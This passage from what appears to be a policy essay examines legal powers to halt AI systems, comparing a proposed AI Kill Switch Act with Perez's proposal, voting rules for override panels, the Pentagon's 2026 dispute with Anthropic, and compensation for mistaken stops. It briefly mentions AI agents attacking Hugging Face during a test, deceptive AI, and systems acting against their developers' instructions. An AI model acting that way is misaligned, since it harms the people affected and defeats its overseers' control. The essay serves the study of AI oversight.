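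Only the second requires any harm, so officials could act on the kind of deception that California merely requires companies to report. But the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could then argue that the test was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A law that Congress passed in response to the attack might therefore not cover a repeat of it.

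The bill would not have authorised the order against Fable 5 either, because the model had not pursued a goal of its own and nobody had shown any harm.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, more than fourteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

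A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. This keeps the company from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets the department reject a request without explaining why. The company can separately petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order, and the court has no deadline for ruling. The procedure is open only to the company under the order, so a hospital that depends on the model could not use it.

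### Reasons, expiry and the return to service

California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a shutdown more fully than the federal bill does, covering the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. It also placed some duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Developers would have had to be able to shut down their models, but they would have decided when to do so. They would have had to state those conditions in advance and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Perez, no American proposal before the federal bill would have let officials halt a running system.

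Perez thinks both proposals leave too many places where an agent could keep running. The model may run on one company's servers and the program that directs it on another's. If the developer stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already sent. If the customer shuts down its server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. He would require whoever controls each of these places to maintain a way to stop the activity there. He would also let the agency that oversees a system give emergency orders to cloud companies, model-hosting services and others that control the infrastructure.

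He attaches more conditions to such an order than the bill does.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Serious, imminent harm |
| Reasons | A report to Congress | Stated in the order |
| Expiry | None | After a short period, unless officials show again that the order is necessary |
| Return to service | No conditions | The order says what must change and who may certify it |
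| Review | For the company, while the order stays in force | Prompt review for the parties affected |

When the government states its reasons for overriding a developer, the company knows what to repair and a court has something to check. Stating the conditions for resuming also lets the company know how the dispute can end and lets a court check whether those conditions have been met. No statute required the government to state such conditions when it let Fable 5 return in stages.

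Automatic expiry is the most debatable of these conditions. It stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but a busy agency might let a justified order lapse. The US Clean Air Act already uses automatic expiry. When there is no time to go to court, the environmental regulator can issue an order that lasts up to sixty days.

In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, with no end date. It lifted the order 20 months later, once it had specified the repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again. Under a sixty-day limit, the FAA would have had to renew the order ten times. This would have been tedious but not very difficult, since the aircraft still had the fault. Renewal is harder when the evidence has weakened, and officials should have to justify their decision again in those cases.

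A narrow stop can include a condition for resuming. California's PAUSE Act, which failed to become law, would have silenced a companion chatbot when a user showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator reviewed the exchange. Perez points out that the moderator would have worked for the operator, so the decision to resume would have stayed inside the company.

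Review can also fail after a challenger wins, if officials reissue the order that the court blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the government's six-month ban on deepwater drilling, partly because the ban treated every rig as equally dangerous. The Interior Department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his order had covered only the first ban. A law on stopping AI systems could prevent this by requiring new evidence before officials repeat a blocked order.

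### How many people should be able to stop a system

Letting each of several officials override a developer guards against one official overlooking a danger, but it also makes a mistaken override more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best. If each relies on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have overvalued the item.

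The argument applies when any one of several people may stop an AI system. It applies in reverse when all of them must agree to stop it, because the person who most underestimates the danger can then keep the system running. It also applies to releasing models, since the most optimistic of several developers may release theirs first.

A worked example shows how much the rule matters. Five judges, who might be officials or outside experts, examine a system independently. If its safeguards are sound, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If they have failed, each has a 60% chance of noticing. (These figures are invented.) When any one judge may stop the system, the chance of a false stop is one minus the chance that all five stay calm:

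**1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%**

If five judges act independently, each misses 40% of real failures, and one alarm is enough to stop the system, the chance of catching a real failure is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99.0%. If two judges must agree, a lone alarm no longer stops the system. When each judge has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of exactly one alarm for a sound system is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.4%, so false stops fall to 2.3%.

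| Judges who must agree | Sound systems stopped | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 91.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 68.3% |
| 4 of 5 | Under 0.01% | 33.7% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.001% | 7.8% |

A single judge would stop 5% of sound systems and catch 60% of failures. Requiring two votes out of five would stop fewer sound systems and catch more failures, but requiring all five would make the override power almost useless.

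The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the judges examine a hundred systems, ten of which have failing safeguards. If any one judge may act, they will on average catch 9.9 of the ten failures and stop about 20 of the 90 sound systems. If two must agree, they will catch 9.1 and stop about two. The second rule stops 18 fewer sound systems but misses 0.8 more failures. Letting any one judge act is better only if missing a failure is at least 24 times as harmful as stopping a sound system. That may well be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is much less likely for software that sorts job applications.

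A law could also vary the rule with the length of the halt. It might let one judge halt a system for a day but require a second judge to extend it. False alarms would be as common as before, but most would end quickly.

The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to override a developer to one Secretary rather than a panel. The Secretary's colleagues may advise but cannot block the order or issue one themselves. This keeps responsibility clear, but a single mistaken judgment can cause a wrongful override or prevent a necessary one.

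### When the judges share their evidence

Like Condorcet's theorem, the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Five judges who read the same report from the developer may all miss a warning sign that the report omits, or all be alarmed by a misleading test result.

If the judges always reach the same answer, the panel is no better than one judge under any voting rule. If they share one answer half the time and judge independently the other half, then with two votes required, false stops rise from 2.3% to 3.6% and the share of failures caught falls from 91.3% to about 76%. Adding more judges who read the same report would help little. Perez encountered this problem in his study, where two models built by rival companies sometimes agreed on a classification that he then rejected.

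Adding a source of evidence is therefore more useful than adding another signature. A hospital's patient records may contain different errors from the developer's logs, and so may an evaluator's own tests, provided the evaluator has a right to see more than the developer chooses to show. Perez would give customers' evidence more weight. If a customer had credible evidence that a system should stop, the European authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Customers would also report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first.

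One argument for letting people act alone is that they may know something the others do not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. The calculation also assumes that anyone who sees a danger will act on it. None of the riders in Somerville stopped the escalator, though any of them could have. If many people have the power to stop a system, each may trust that someone else will use it.

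### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Besides making honest mistakes, an official may use the power to overrule a developer for a purpose other than correcting failed oversight, as Anthropic accused the Defense Department of doing in 2026.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, according to the court record quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

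A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the government went further. According to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

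The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, and they ended differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to retaliate against its critics (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

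In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic would not remove certain limits. Nobody in this dispute claimed that Claude's safeguards had failed. An official with the power to override a developer can also use it to weaken the developer's rules, though people usually discuss that power as a way to make AI safer.

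The Kill Switch Act would be poorly suited to that purpose because it requires a covered incident. But its definition of loss of control includes a system that acts against the instructions of its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting, and the bill does not define "operator". If a military user told Claude to select targets and it refused, a hostile official might call the refusal a loss of control. The company could answer that it designed the model to refuse, so the model was not pursuing an unintended goal. That argument should succeed in court, but the order would remain in force until it did. Congress could fix this by specifying that a refusal the developer intended is not a covered incident.

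The dispute also shows how slow review can be. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The court promised to work quickly but did not rule until 25 September, three weeks after the 180 days for removing Claude had run out. The same court would hear appeals under the Kill Switch Act, and a wait of five and a half months might harm a developer as much as losing.

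### The cost of waiting for certainty

Protections against misuse take time, and a dangerous system may keep running in the meantime. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have fifteen days to report a covered incident. The Secretary might not learn of sabotage until two weeks after it began, and could not act on a clear warning that an incident was about to happen. Perez's trigger of serious, imminent harm would allow an earlier order but would also give officials more room to exaggerate a threat.

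The grounding of the 737 MAX shows that regulators can act before they fully understand a fault. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed the next day, and the FAA was the last of the main regulators to act, on 13 March. None waited for the crash investigation to finish. They could act this fast partly because two crashes had made the danger plain, whereas the first sign of an oversight failure in an AI system may be only some odd messages in a log.

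A short halt needs less evidence than a long one, so most of the safeguards can come after the halt begins. An official would give reasons for the order and then have to defend it before an independent reviewer within days. The Kill Switch Act allows a fast order and sets a short deadline for reconsidering it, but the Secretary who gave the order decides whether it was right.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop

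The bill provides no compensation if an order turns out to be a mistake. The losses could be large and outlast the order. Perez notes that after the drilling ban, permits for deepwater wells fell by about 71%, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill and other pressures may have contributed.

In an ordinary American lawsuit, someone who wins a temporary injunction usually has to provide security to compensate the other side if the court should not have granted it. Federal agencies are exempt from this requirement, and the federal government is largely immune from damages claims over decisions that involve judgment or policy. So the developer and its customers would probably bear the cost of a mistaken order.

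Making the government pay for mistaken stop orders would give officials a reason to check their evidence, but it might also deter them from issuing justified ones. The amount it would owe depends on the voting rule. If each mistaken stop costs $50 million, the panel that reviews a hundred systems would cause about $1 billion of losses when any one judge can order a stop and about $100 million when two must agree. A public fund could more easily afford the smaller amount.

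A reasonable compromise would be to compensate companies when a court finds that officials had no adequate basis for an order, but not when a sensible order proves unnecessary in hindsight. An official who halts a model on good evidence has done what the law requires, even if later tests clear the model. Similarly, a railway passenger who pulls the emergency alarm commits an offence only if they have no reasonable cause, so an honest mistake is not punished. The same test would suit an employee or customer whose report leads to a stop.

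Compensating the developer would not help a patient whose hospital lost its triage system overnight. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider whether developers should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of a model. These preparations would reduce the harm from a mistaken stop, so officials could justify a stop on weaker evidence. For example, an official who suspects that a triage model is unsafe could stop it with less proof if the hospital has enough trained nurses to rank patients without it for a weekend.
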